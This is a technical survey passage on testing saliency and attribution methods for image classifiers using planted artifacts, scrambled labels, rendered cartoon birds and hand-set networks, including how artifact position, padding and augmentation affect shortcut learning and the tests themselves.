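Researchers call a network's tendency to prefer easily learned features simplicity bias. It can lead a network to neglect an object that it is able to learn. Dagaev and colleagues trained a large network on plain handwritten digits, and it recognised 99.6% of new ones. When they gave each digit class its own typical colour in training, the same kind of network scored 99.9% on coloured digits but only 38.4% on plain ones. A network trained on plain digits still scored 96.9% on coloured ones, so the change in appearance is unlikely to explain the drop. Which features are easiest to learn depends on the network, however. Zhou and colleagues point out that networks are particularly biased towards texture, so a mark that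 looks obvious to a person may not be the easiest feature for a network to learn.

Tsoy and Konstantinov show how much the strength of the mark and the choice of network can matter. They blended a small handwritten digit into the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 picture. The comparison networks were trained with random digits. For the other networks, Tsoy and Konstantinov replaced the random digit with the one assigned to the picture's class in 15 of every 16 training pictures, or in 127 of every 128. All the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives their error rates on test pictures with random digits, where a network that used only the digit would be wrong about 90% of the time.

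| Network | Random digits in training | Strong digit, 15 of 16 | Strong digit, 127 of 128 | Faint digit, 127 of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9% | 5.1% | 11.6% | 5.4% |
| DeiT-Ti | 3.4% | 8.6% | 17.5% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3% | 11.5% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| VGG-11 | 7.2% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 29.2% |

Making exceptions eight times rarer roughly doubles the error, but ConvNeXt-T still classifies 88% of the objects correctly after training on data where the digit almost perfectly predicted the label. The assumption behind an artifact test, that the network relies on the artifact, would be false for most of that network's predictions.

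The order of the networks also suggests that difficulty with the object makes a network rely more on the artifact. The networks that make more mistakes when the digit is useless are also harmed more when it is informative. This is weak evidence, because there are only four networks and they differ in many other ways. Zhou and colleagues use the same idea in their own test by choosing pairs of bird species that networks easily confuse.

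Two differences may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that a line on 30% of pictures is enough to mislead a network. Telling red from blue is easier than reading ten different digits, and Tsoy and Konstantinov's networks had already learned a good deal about objects from ImageNet. Such pretraining offers only limited protection, however. Bacha and George fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to tell sheep from cows, with a red square on the training sheep, and it often mistook sheep without the square for cows. The pretrained network that ignored the photographer's tag in PASCAL VOC faced an easier test, since only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag.

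A network can also retain what it learned about the object while its output follows the artifact. To measure this, Tsoy and Konstantinov train a hybrid. Its early layers belong to the network trained on class digits, and its later layers train at the same time on pictures with random digits. If $E_s$ is the error of the network trained on class digits, $E_c$ that of the comparison network and $E_h$ that of the hybrid, then the early layers' share of the damage is

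$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{E_h - E_c}{E_s - E_c}$$

When only the last layer was trained on random digits, this share was between a fifth and a quarter for all four networks, with the strong digit in 127 of 128 pictures. For ResNet-18, that would reduce the error from 25.3% to about 9%. The earlier layers still held most of the information about the objects, but the original last layer had failed to use it.

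The reverse hybrid, with early layers from the comparison network, shows which layers encode the digit. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mainly encode the artifact and deep ones mainly discard the object, with no single layer responsible. "Shallow" is relative, since in VGG-11 the fourth of six blocks of layers accounted for 72% of the encoding. Finding the object or the artifact in a network's internal features therefore does not settle premise 2, which is about what changes the output.

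## Establishing that the network relies on the artifact

To prove premise 2, an experimenter can scramble the labels so that only a network that uses the artifact scores well, edit the test pictures and see whether the output changes, or skip training and set the network's weights by hand. These proofs differ in strength and apply to different networks.

### Scrambling the labels

Zhou and colleagues keep each picture's original label with probability $r$ and switch it otherwise. They then plant the artifact according to the new label. In the example of cats and dogs, every picture now labelled "cat" gets a logo, whichever animal it shows.

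A network that ignores the logo has only the rest of the picture to go on. Even if it recognises every animal, its best policy is to name the animal when $r$ is above one half and the other animal when $r$ is below. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most

$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.8$, that is 80%. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues explain the logic by comparing three networks. One trained on the original data might reach 100% accuracy. One trained on the scrambled labels without an artifact cannot be expected to exceed $p^*$. If a third network, trained on the scrambled labels with the artifact, exceeds $p^*$, only the artifact can explain the difference.

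The bound applies to new pictures whose labels the experimenter has scrambled in the same way. A large network can memorise the scrambled labels of its training pictures, so high accuracy on those pictures is not evidence that it relies on the artifact. With more than two classes, the bound is the highest probability, across all classes and labels, that a picture from a given class receives a given new label. For ten classes and completely random labels, it is 10%.

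A network may also beat the bound by luck if the test set is small. On $N$ test pictures, the probability that a network ignoring the artifact gets $k$ or more right is at most

$$\sum_{n=k}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

Zhou and colleagues trained each network on a pair of bird species and had 100 test pictures of each species, so $N = 200$. With $r = 0.5$, a network that ignores the artifact should get about 100 right, and it gets 120 or more with a probability of about 0.003. A score of 120 would therefore be convincing evidence for one network, but they trained 100, and if all of them had ignored the artifact, the chance that at least one reached 120 would have been about one in four. They used a much stricter threshold, analysing only networks with an accuracy above 95%, which luck alone would produce with a probability below $10^{-43}$. Seventy of the 100 networks passed,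 so their results describe artifacts that networks learned well.

Exceeding the bound proves only that the network relies on the artifact to some extent. With $r = 0.8$, animal and logo conflict in a fifth of the pictures, which show a cat without a logo or a dog with one. A network could reach 85% accuracy by following the logo in a quarter of these pictures and the animal in all the others. Near-perfect accuracy is stronger evidence, because the network must follow the logo in nearly all the conflicting pictures. Even then, the animal may raise or lower the network's confidence, which matters because a saliency map explains the score and not just the answer.

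How much of the map's total score the logo should receive is therefore unclear. Zhou and colleagues concede that no standard answer exists for $r$ above 0.5, and they use Shapley values to get a range. Let $a_M$ be the network's accuracy when it has only the artifact to go on, $a_O$ its accuracy with only the rest of the picture, and $p$ its accuracy with both. With neither, it is right half the time. The two Shapley values are

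$$v_M = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_M - 0.5) + (p - a_O)\right], \qquad v_O = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_O - 0.5) + (p - a_M)\right]$$

For a perfect network, $p$ and $a_M$ are both 1, so the artifact's share of the total, $v_M/(v_M+v_O)$, is $1.5 - a_O$. Since $a_O$ is at most $r$, this share is at least $1.5 - r$. It is therefore at least 70% for $r = 0.8$, and can be anything from 50% to 100% if the labels are left unchanged. In the second case, a map that gives the logo half its score and a map that gives it the entire score would both be acceptable. These shares also divide up the network's accuracy, so an attribution method that divides up something else need not match them.

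Only $r = 0.5$ gives a definite target. The rest of the picture then carries no information about the label, so the network gains nothing by learning the object, and the artifact's share should be 100%. Zhou and colleagues also started from random weights instead of pretraining on ImageNet, so their networks had not already learned about birds. The bird may still occasionally affect the output of a network that is 95% accurate, but they consider this effect too small to explain a low score.

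A test in which the artifact is the only predictive feature doesn't show whether a saliency map can distinguish it from other features the network might have used. In a hospital, an X-ray may contain both a timestamp and real signs of disease, and the person reading the map wants to know which one the network used. Missing the artifact in the simpler test is strong evidence against a method, but a method that finds it there may still fail in the hospital.

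Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first try their attribution methods on networks trained on scrambled labels, which are certain to use a known feature, before examining the model they plan to deploy. This test can expose a bad method, but it doesn't show whether the model to be deployed uses the artifact.

### Editing the picture

To find out which rule the network has learned, the experimenter can edit test pictures and compare the outputs. Four rules fit the original training pictures, because "cat" could depend on the animal, the logo, either one, or both together. Removing the logo from cats and adding it to dogs distinguishes all four. Either edit alone leaves two pairs of rules that produce the same output. For example, if removing the logo from cats changes nothing, the network may ignore the logo, or it may answer "cat" when either the animal or the logo is present.

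In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks relied on a planted artifact by removing it. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, varying how often a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the right caption. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, reasoning that accuracy would remain high if a network had used the object and fall if it had used the caption.

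All four networks did well on cabs without captions, including the one trained with captions that always named the correct class. On cucumbers without captions, accuracy rose as wrong captions became more common in the training set. So a network may rely on an artifact for one class and not for another, even if the artifact predicts both equally well. Accuracy averaged over all classes would not show this difference.

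The researchers used the experiment to check their own method, TCAV. TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal activations that separates examples of a concept, such as captions, from other pictures. The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. The TCAV scores closely followed the accuracies on uncaptioned photographs.

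Saliency maps did much worse. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and asked them to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People rated the more important one higher 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

This finding depends on the ground truth, which is firmer for one of the study's two networks than for the other. The first network was trained only on images with random captions, so using the captions could not have improved its predictions. People who looked at its maps for cabs saw no difference in importance between picture and caption, so either the maps or people's reading of them clearly failed. The second network was trained only on images with correct captions. Its good accuracy on uncaptioned cabs could mean that it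 relied on the picture alone, or that it could use either the picture or the caption. People judged the caption more important to this network, and they may not have been entirely wrong. Testing it on a cab captioned "zebra" would have helped to show whether it used the caption.

### Birds with removable parts

Removing a caption from a photograph leaves an ordinary photograph, but cutting out part of an object leaves a hole, and the network's output may change because of the hole. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid this by rendering cartoon birds from 3D models. To remove a beak, they render the same scene without it. Each bird has one of 4 types of beak, 6 of wing, 4 of feet, 3 of eyes and 9 of tail, which gives 2,592 possible combinations, of which 50 serve as species.

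They also trained the network to handle birds with missing parts. In half of the training pictures, they removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, and counted every species that matched the remaining parts as correct. The importance of part $j$ is then $g_j$ from the intervention formula of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the drop in the species' score when only that part is missing.

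The experiment measures reliance for every part of every test picture, rather than inferring it from accuracy. For the three standard networks, removing a background object lowered the species' score by less than 5% in at least 99% of cases, so a map that highlights these objects is almost always wrong.

However, training on incomplete birds may make a network use more parts than it would if trained only on complete birds. If the beak is often missing, for example, training encourages the network to learn the tail as well. The measured importances describe only the network trained in this way.

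When several cues are each sufficient, the effect of removing just one is also hard to interpret. Only 50 of the 2,592 combinations exist, so two or three parts can be enough to identify a species. Suppose a network uses only the beak and the tail, and outputs 1 if it recognises the species and 0 if not. The table compares a network for which either part is enough with one that needs both.

| Change in output, or value assigned | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
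|---|---|---|
| Remove one part from a complete bird | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both parts together | 1 | 1 |
| Add one part to a bird with neither | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each part | ½ | ½ |

By the formula for $g_j$, neither part matters to the first network, although they are the only parts it uses. For the second network, the two importances add up to 2, twice the total change in output. Shapley values add up to the total change in both columns, but they are the same for both networks. None of these numbers is wrong, because each measures something different. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes the network handles each part separately, which a real network may not do.

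Their scoring deals with this only in part. On one score, a map gets full marks if it highlights any set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species, so a map that shows only the beak loses nothing for leaving out the tail. But this is ground truth about the data, and the network may have used the tail. On another score, a map loses marks for highlighting an unimportant part, defined as one whose removal lowers the network's score for the species by less than 5%. If the network accepts either the beak or the tail, both would count as unimportant, and the map would lose marks on this score for highlighting the beak.

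Removing the planted logo and the animal separately and then together takes only four versions of each picture: both present, the logo alone, the animal alone, and neither. Covering every combination of five bird parts takes 32 versions.

### Does the formula favour occlusion?

Occlusion computes a map from the same difference as $g_j$, the output before a removal minus the output after it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues give the same formula for the ground truth and for such methods' estimates. An occlusion method that removed the same bird parts in the same way would score perfectly by definition, so similar methods might have an unfair advantage too.

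RISE, one such related method, covers the image with many random masks and scores each pixel by the network's average output when that pixel is visible. Hesse and colleagues compared each attribution method's ranking of the five parts with the ranking given by $g_j$. In the table, 1 means that the rankings always agreed, and 0.5 means that they were unrelated on average.

| Attribution method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
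|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

RISE ranks first on one network and second on the other two, which suggests a small advantage at most. On ResNet-50, the order of the four methods means little, because their scores are close and retraining the same network changed the score of integrated gradients by 0.022. RISE likely does not do better partly because its masks are crude rectangular blurs, whereas the ground truth comes from removing exactly one part. The network's training also did not prepare it for such masks.

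Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2026) extended the FunnyBirds method to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. They measured similarity by scaling the map and the ground truth to a total of 1 each and adding up the overlap, so a perfect score is 1.

For the silhouettes, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues kept the 47 species that differ in shape. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network, both scored 0.380, while RISE scored 0.343 and LIME 0.293. These gaps are small compared with the variation between pictures, which had a standard deviation of 0.43 for the top two methods. On a second measure, which tests whether a map scores important pixels above randomly chosen ones, LIME came first with 0.932, and integrated gradients was near the chance level of 0.5. The researchers explain that LIME's segments separate the bird from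 the empty background. LIME can therefore do well on this measure without identifying which part of the bird mattered.

Using silhouettes also brings back the problem that rendering had solved. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove a part by setting its pixels to the background value. Removing an eye inside the outline of the head this way would leave a hole in the silhouette, even though the eye was invisible before.

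To make a time series, they traced the bird's outline and recorded the distance of each point from a fixed centre. RISE did best, with a similarity of 0.522, and they concluded that perturbation-based methods suit sequential data. But every method they compared perturbs the input, so RISE's lead doesn't show that perturbation beats gradients. Their classifier was also mediocre, with an F1 score of 0.63 out of 1. The low score matters less than it would with scrambled labels, because $g_j$ describes what changes the output whether the output is right or wrong.

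The tables produced the clearest result, and it favoured the gradient. Each row had three numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. "Removing" a feature meant lowering it by a single step. For so small a change,

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } j \text{ one step lower}) \approx 0.01 \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

and the factor of 0.01 disappears when the values are scaled to a total of 1. The ground truth was thus a gradient in all but name. The gradient method scored 0.980, integrated gradients 0.642 and LIME 0.560. Integrated gradients describes the change from a baseline of zero to the actual value, so a low score here may only mean that it answered a different question.

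The formula favours whichever attribution method makes the same kind of change as the experimenter, rather than occlusion in general. For someone looking for shortcuts, removing the whole logo is the right change, because the practical question is what the network would do without it. A benchmark based on this change measures how well a method predicts that, so a method can score badly even if it correctly computes the quantity it is defined to compute.

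### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues doubt that designing the data tells experimenters enough about what a network relies on. They trained a network on just two pictures. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both correctly when only the shapes near the edges remained. With only the central shapes, it got one of the two right, which is no better than guessing. They conclude that it had ignored the centre completely. That is a lot to infer from two test pictures that the network had never seen, but the example does show that a network can reach perfect accuracy without using every feature that predicts the label.

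They avoid the problem by setting all the weights themselves. In their main environment, called AttributionLab, images contain patches of several colours on a plain background, and the network has to name the colour with the most pixels. It is built from the usual components, above all the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, which returns $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The following unit returns 1 if a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 if it is not:

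$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

Subtracting two such units gives a detector for one exact number:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

A colour is a triple of whole numbers for red, green and blue. To recognise the colour $(R, G, B)$, the network adds up three detectors and subtracts 2:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

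The result is 1 only if all three numbers match. Later layers add up the matches for each colour, and these counts are the class scores. Every pixel in a patch therefore contributes to a score, and all pixels of one colour contribute equally. When the network converts the counts to probabilities, pixels of the other colours lower the probability of the class. The ground-truth mask therefore has positive and negative regions as well as a known outline. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, comparable in size to a small trained network.

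Zhang and colleagues score maps by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of attribution inside the mask, and recall is the average absolute score there, after all scores are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A method passes at an F1 of 0.5. They note that if a method is supposed to work for every network of a certain type, one failure refutes that claim, but a pass on one network does not confirm it.

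DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs of its attributions. It failed when they scored positive and negative evidence separately, although it is designed to tell them apart. Attribution share would not have revealed this failure because it uses absolute values. Grad-CAM passed on positive evidence alone, against a mask that they had smoothed to allow for its coarse maps. LIME's result depended on how it divided the image. It failed with one segmentation algorithm, passed at 0.5 but not at 0.6 with a second, and passed at both with SAM, a large pretrained segmentation model. When LIME misses an artifact, the segmentation may therefore be the cause.

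Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey. This improvement means less than it seems to, because integrated gradients always gives zero to pixels that match the baseline. With the true background as the baseline, the whole background therefore scores zero and all remaining pixels lie in the unsigned mask, so precision is perfect whatever the network does. The baseline in effect supplies the patch locations, and no such baseline exists for a photograph.

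Zhang and colleagues also used the environment to measure how unfamiliar images affect the usual perturbation tests. They ranked attribution methods by F1 and again by these tests. One of the tests, insertion, adds pixels to an image in order of their scores and records how the output changes. When the network had channels that reacted erratically to unknown colours, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. Without those channels, it was 0.42 and 0.61. This supports Hesse and colleagues' decision to include incomplete birds in training. But agreement was only moderate even without the erratic channels, so unfamiliar colours can't be the only weakness of these tests.

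Handmade networks fully establish premise 2, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully resemble trained ones. The colour detector's response drops from 1 to 0 if any of the three numbers changes by a single unit. A filter learned from photographs is unlikely to behave this way, and the abrupt drop gives gradient methods an unusually jagged function to analyse. Zhang and colleagues also show maps from a network trained on ImageNet in which DeepSHAP gives opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, as it does in AttributionLab. The similarity is suggestive, but nobody knows which signs are correct for the ImageNet network.

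## What fixed position and size do to the network and the test

In the cat example, the logo always sits in the same corner, and it covers the same pixels at the same scale in every picture unless the training software crops, flips or rescales them. A network can then detect the logo with a template, a fixed set of pixel weights that are large in that corner and zero elsewhere. Such a network doesn't need to recognise logos in general, and it may not detect the same logo a few pixels away. The fixed position also makes the test easier to pass, because one ground-truth mask fits every picture.

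### A template for one place

A linear classifier shows how much the position can matter. Suppose each image is 56 by 56 pixels of independent random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Half the images belong to the class "cat", and in those the experimenter adds 0.5 to every pixel of an 8 by 8 square. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, and outputs "cat" if the sum exceeds a threshold.

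If the square is always in the same place, the best weights are 1 inside it and 0 outside. The sum of 64 noisy pixels has a standard deviation of 8, and the artifact raises it by $64 \times 0.5 = 32$. With the threshold halfway, at 16, the accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{16}{8}\right) = \Phi(2) \approx 97.7\%$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The gradient of the sum at pixel $i$ is just $w_i$, so the gradient map is a bright square exactly on the artifact, and its attribution share is 100%.

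Now suppose the experimenter divides the image into a grid of 49 such squares and puts the artifact in a different one each time, at random. No pixel is more informative than any other, so the best linear rule weights them all equally. The artifact still adds 32 to the sum, but the noise now comes from all 3,136 pixels and has a standard deviation of 56. Accuracy falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{16}{56}\right) \approx \Phi(0.29) \approx 61\%$$

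The gradient map is now uniformly grey. The artifact gets 1/49 of the total, or 2%, the same as it would get from a random map. Yet the map correctly describes a rule that uses every pixel equally, and the rule does better than guessing only because of the artifact. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros would score each pixel $w_i x_i$. On average, the signed scores sum to 32 inside the artifact and 0 outside, but attribution share uses absolute values, so the artifact gets only about 2.3%.

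The smaller network of Dagaev and colleagues, which learned the three-pixel lines, is a practical example of such a template. Its four filters had a linear activation and fed directly into the output layer, so the network amounts to one weight per pixel and colour channel for each class. It could learn the line partly because the line was always in the upper left corner.

### Searching the whole image

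A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position. If a pooling step then keeps only the strongest response, the network can find the artifact anywhere. In the example, this means adding up the pixels in each of the 49 squares and comparing the largest sum with a threshold. Measured in standard deviations, the sum for an empty square varies around 0 and the sum for the artifact around 4. With a threshold of $t$, the accuracy is

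$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi(t)^{49} + 1 - \Phi(t-4)\,\Phi(t)^{48}\right]$$

The first term is the probability that all 49 squares of an unmarked image stay below the threshold. The product at the end is the probability that a marked image stays below the threshold everywhere, in which case the classifier misses the artifact. The best threshold is about 2.9, which gives an accuracy of 89%.

The gradient passes back only through the winning square. In a marked image, that square is the artifact about 94% of the time, so the map follows the artifact wherever it appears. The table compares the three rules, with attribution shares averaged over marked images.

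| Rule | Accuracy, one place | Accuracy, 49 places | Gradient share, one place | Gradient share, 49 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template for one square | 97.7% | 51% | 100% | 2% |
| Equal weight everywhere | 61% | 61% | 2% | 2% |
| Strongest of 49 squares | 89% | 89% | 94% | 94% |

When the artifact never moves, a network that searches the whole image loses some accuracy, because the other 48 squares can only cause false alarms. Training with a fixed artifact therefore encourages even a convolutional network to learn the artifact's position.

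The design of the network also affects how many training images it needs to find a moving artifact. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024) analyses a similar task, in which a signal appears in one of $k$ patches of $d$ pixels each and the signal's sign determines the label. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a fully connected network needs at least on the order of $\sigma^2k^2d$ images. A locally connected network, which processes small patches with separate weights for each, needs at least on the order of $\sigma^2kd$. A convolutional network needs at most about $\sigma^2(k+d)$, apart from logarithmic factors. The fully connected network needs one factor of $k$ because it must find the patches and another because it must learn the signal separately in each.

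For 49 patches of 64 pixels, $k^2d$ is about 154,000, $kd$ is about 3,100, and $k+d$ is 113. The formulas leave out constants, so these values are not estimates of how many training images a network needs. They suggest that moving the artifact makes it far harder to learn for a network without shared filters than for a convolutional one.

### Padding tells the network where it is

Many convolutional networks retain information about position. VGG networks pass their last feature maps to a fully connected layer with separate weights for each position. ResNet-18 averages its last feature maps over all positions, but its features can still encode position because of zero padding. Near the border, part of each filter extends past the edge of the picture, and the software usually fills the missing pixels with zeros. These zeros leave a trace in the features that later layers can use to determine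 how far away the border is.

Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, show the effect in segmentation networks that label each pixel of a skin image as lesion or background. In the ISIC 2017 collection, lesions tend to lie near the centre, so a pixel whose features contain traces of padding is almost always background. Lin and colleagues trained one U-Net, a common segmentation network, on the original images and another on randomly chosen quarters of the images, in which lesions often touch the border. When they tested both on such quarters, the first network got worse towards the border and hardly ever labelled a pixel at the very edge as lesion. The second did about equally well everywhere.

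Enlarging a quarter to full size also doubles the lesion's size, so the networks' training images differed in both scale and lesion position. Position remains the better explanation, though, because scale alone would not obviously hurt performance more at the edges than at the centre. Lin and colleagues suggest that filling the border with reflected or repeated pixels might weaken the shortcut but not remove it, because those pixels also form recognisable patterns. They prefer random cropping, which breaks the link between the border and the label.

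A classifier can use position too. In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) painted an identical dot on every CIFAR-10 training picture, in a different place for each class, so that the dot's position identified the class. On clean test pictures, a ResNet-18 trained this way was right 41.9% of the time, compared with 75.1% for one trained without dots. When the dot's colour identified the class instead, accuracy was 28.5%. The absence of dots may have lowered accuracy a little on its own, but the first network's 33-point loss is hard to explain unless it had learned to use the dot's position.

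Müller and colleagues also trained a second network to remove from the pictures whatever the classifier relied on. It changed the colour of the coloured dots, but where position was the clue, it painted over the dots with an approximate background. With this network in place during training, accuracy on clean pictures was 69.0% for the position dots and 70.5% for the coloured dots.

Experimenters often plant artifacts in image corners, where the artifacts cover little of the object. In the corners, padding also gives a network the clearest information about position. A convolutional network can therefore learn a rule that applies only when the mark is near two borders, even though its filters could detect the mark anywhere.

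### What augmentation does to the mark

Augmentation can weaken the planted correlation. A common procedure for 32 by 32 pictures adds 4 blank pixels on every side and then cuts out a random 32 by 32 crop. The crop can start at any of 9 positions in each direction, so there are 81 possible crops. If the artifact is a 3 by 3 mark in the upper left corner of the original picture, then in each direction 5 of the 9 starting positions keep the mark's full extent, 2 cut off part of it, and 2 remove it.

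| What the crop shows | Number of crops | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| The whole mark | $5 \times 5 = 25$ | 31% |
| Part of the mark | $7 \times 7 - 25 = 24$ | 30% |
| Nothing of the mark | $81 - 7 \times 7 = 32$ | 40% |

If every cat has the mark and no dog does, the mark predicts the label perfectly in the original files, but random cropping during training removes it from some of the cats. A network that outputs "cat" whenever any part of the mark is visible gets only 49 of every 81 cropped cats right, along with all the dogs, so its training accuracy is about 80% if there are equal numbers of cats and dogs. To do better, the network has to learn something about the animals. Experimenters usually don't crop the test pictures at random, so every test cat has the whole mark, and the mark predicts the label better in the test than in training.

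Cropping also moves the mark. The whole mark can appear in 25 positions, which together cover a 7 by 7 area in the corner. If the software also flips half the pictures horizontally, the mark appears in the upper right corner as well, and the area where the network may have learned to detect it grows from 9 pixels to 98. Some procedures enlarge each crop to the full size of the picture. Enlarging a crop that covers a quarter of the picture doubles the mark's width and height, so the network also trains on the mark at different scales.

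The experimenter can avoid losses from cropping by placing the mark at least 4 pixels from every edge, where all 81 crops include it, or by adding it after augmentation, so that it always covers the same pixels. Adding it after augmentation makes the mark unusually easy to learn, because the animal still varies in position and direction while the mark does not. This works well for testing whether a method can find a mark that the network relies on. But a real watermark is already in the file when augmentation begins, so planting the mark first is more realistic for studying how a network would treat a watermark.

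### Squares in skin and chest images

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) compared a square in a fixed place with one in random places. They measured how much the networks relied on the square, but did not score saliency maps. They trained ResNet-18 networks to find pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in 2,914 chest X-rays from CheXpert and malignant lesions in 1,120 skin images from ISIC 2017. By default, they did not flip or rotate the images.

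They added a small square to the training images and varied how strongly it was associated with disease. In the test images, the square was equally common in both classes. They measured bias as the proportion of diseased cases the network detects when the square is present minus the proportion it detects when the square is absent. A value of 1 means that the network detects every diseased case with a square and none without one. Networks trained on images without squares had values of about 0.02 on the chest images and 0.05 on the skin images.

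| Strength of association in training | Chest, fixed place | Chest, random places | Skin, fixed place | Skin, random places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 85% | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 75% | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

When the association is perfect, fixing the square's position makes little difference. When the association has exceptions, the networks rely more on the fixed square in every comparison, though some of the gaps are small relative to the variation between training runs. This is a reason to keep the mark in one place in an artifact test, since the premise that most often fails is that the network relies on the mark.

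Networks trained with a perfectly predictive square also learned less about the disease when the square was fixed than when it was random. Boland and colleagues tested them on clean images and measured the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. On the chest images, the AUC was 0.60 after training with a fixed square and 0.70 after training with random ones, compared with 0.75 for a network trained without squares. On the skin images, the three values were 0.67, 0.75 and 0.81. Both chest networks trained with squares detected almost no diseased cases when the square was absent, but the one trained with random squares still ranked clean images fairly well.

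Adding flips and rotations of up to 15 degrees had mixed effects. With a perfectly predictive square in a fixed place, the bias fell from 0.78 to 0.16 on skin images but only from 1.00 to 0.98 on chest images. The AUC on clean chest images still rose from 0.60 to 0.71, so the augmentation had helped the network learn about the disease without noticeably reducing its reliance on the square. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy on clean images could easily and wrongly conclude that the shortcut had weakened. With random squares and weaker associations, flips and rotations increased the bias on chest images, from 0.42 to 0.53 at 85% and from 0.20 to 0.35 at 75%.

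CutMix, which replaces part of one training picture with a patch from another, weakened the shortcut more consistently, especially for random squares. When the association was perfect, it reduced the bias for random squares to 0.13 on chest images and 0.12 on skin images, but only to 0.50 and 0.36 for fixed squares. A network trained with a standard set of augmentations may therefore hardly use the planted artifact.

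### One mask for every picture

A fixed position helps make the network rely on the artifact, but it makes the score less informative. If the artifact is always in the same corner, always pointing there wins the pointing game, and a constant map that is bright there and black everywhere else gets an attribution share of 100% on every picture. Any method that tends to favour that corner regardless of the artifact also gets an inflated score.

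The problem is built into the average score. Let $A_n$ be the absolute saliency map for picture $n$, scaled so that its scores add up to 1, and let $\bar{A}$ be the average of all $N$ maps. If every picture has the same mask $F$, then

$$\sum_{i \in F} \bar{A}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i \in F} A_{n,i}$$

The left side is the attribution share of the average map, and the right side is the average share of the individual maps. The two are always equal, so replacing every map with the average map would not change the attribution method's score. With a fixed artifact, then, average attribution share does not measure whether a map shows anything specific to its picture.

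If the artifact moves, each picture has its own mask $F_n$, and the average map becomes a useful baseline. The method's gain over that baseline is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\sum_{i \in F_n} A_{n,i} - \sum_{i \in F_n} \bar{A}_i\right)$$

If the artifact appears equally often in each of the 49 squares of the earlier example, the average map scores exactly 1/49, or about 2%, no matter what the map looks like. If a method's average share is 60%, about 58 of those percentage points would then come from following the artifact.

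A constant map can still be faithful. The gradient map for the linear template is the same for every image, and it is faithful because the template always uses the same square. A zero gain on a fixed artifact shows that the test can't distinguish a faithful map from one that highlights the corner regardless of what the network uses. To distinguish them, the experimenter can train a second network with the artifact in another corner and check whether the maps move with it.

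Placing the artifact at random within a small area solves only part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues write "IMG" and four random digits at a random position inside a rectangle, and use the whole rectangle as the mask. Because the text moves, no fixed template fits it tightly, but the mask is still the same for every picture. A map that fills the rectangle evenly also gets the same attribution share as one that traces the letters.

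Constant maps can also score well on measures that don't use a mask. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* tests HalfCAM, a map that gives every pixel 0.5 except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. One popular measure, Average Drop, multiplies the picture by its map and records how far the probability of the class falls. HalfCAM only dims the picture, so the network can still recognise most of what it shows. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, HalfCAM's Average Drop results were comparable to those of real methods. HalfCAM also scored well on ADCC, which combines Average Drop with two other measures. It scored poorly on a measure that compares deleting the highest-scoring pixels first with deleting the lowest-scoring first.

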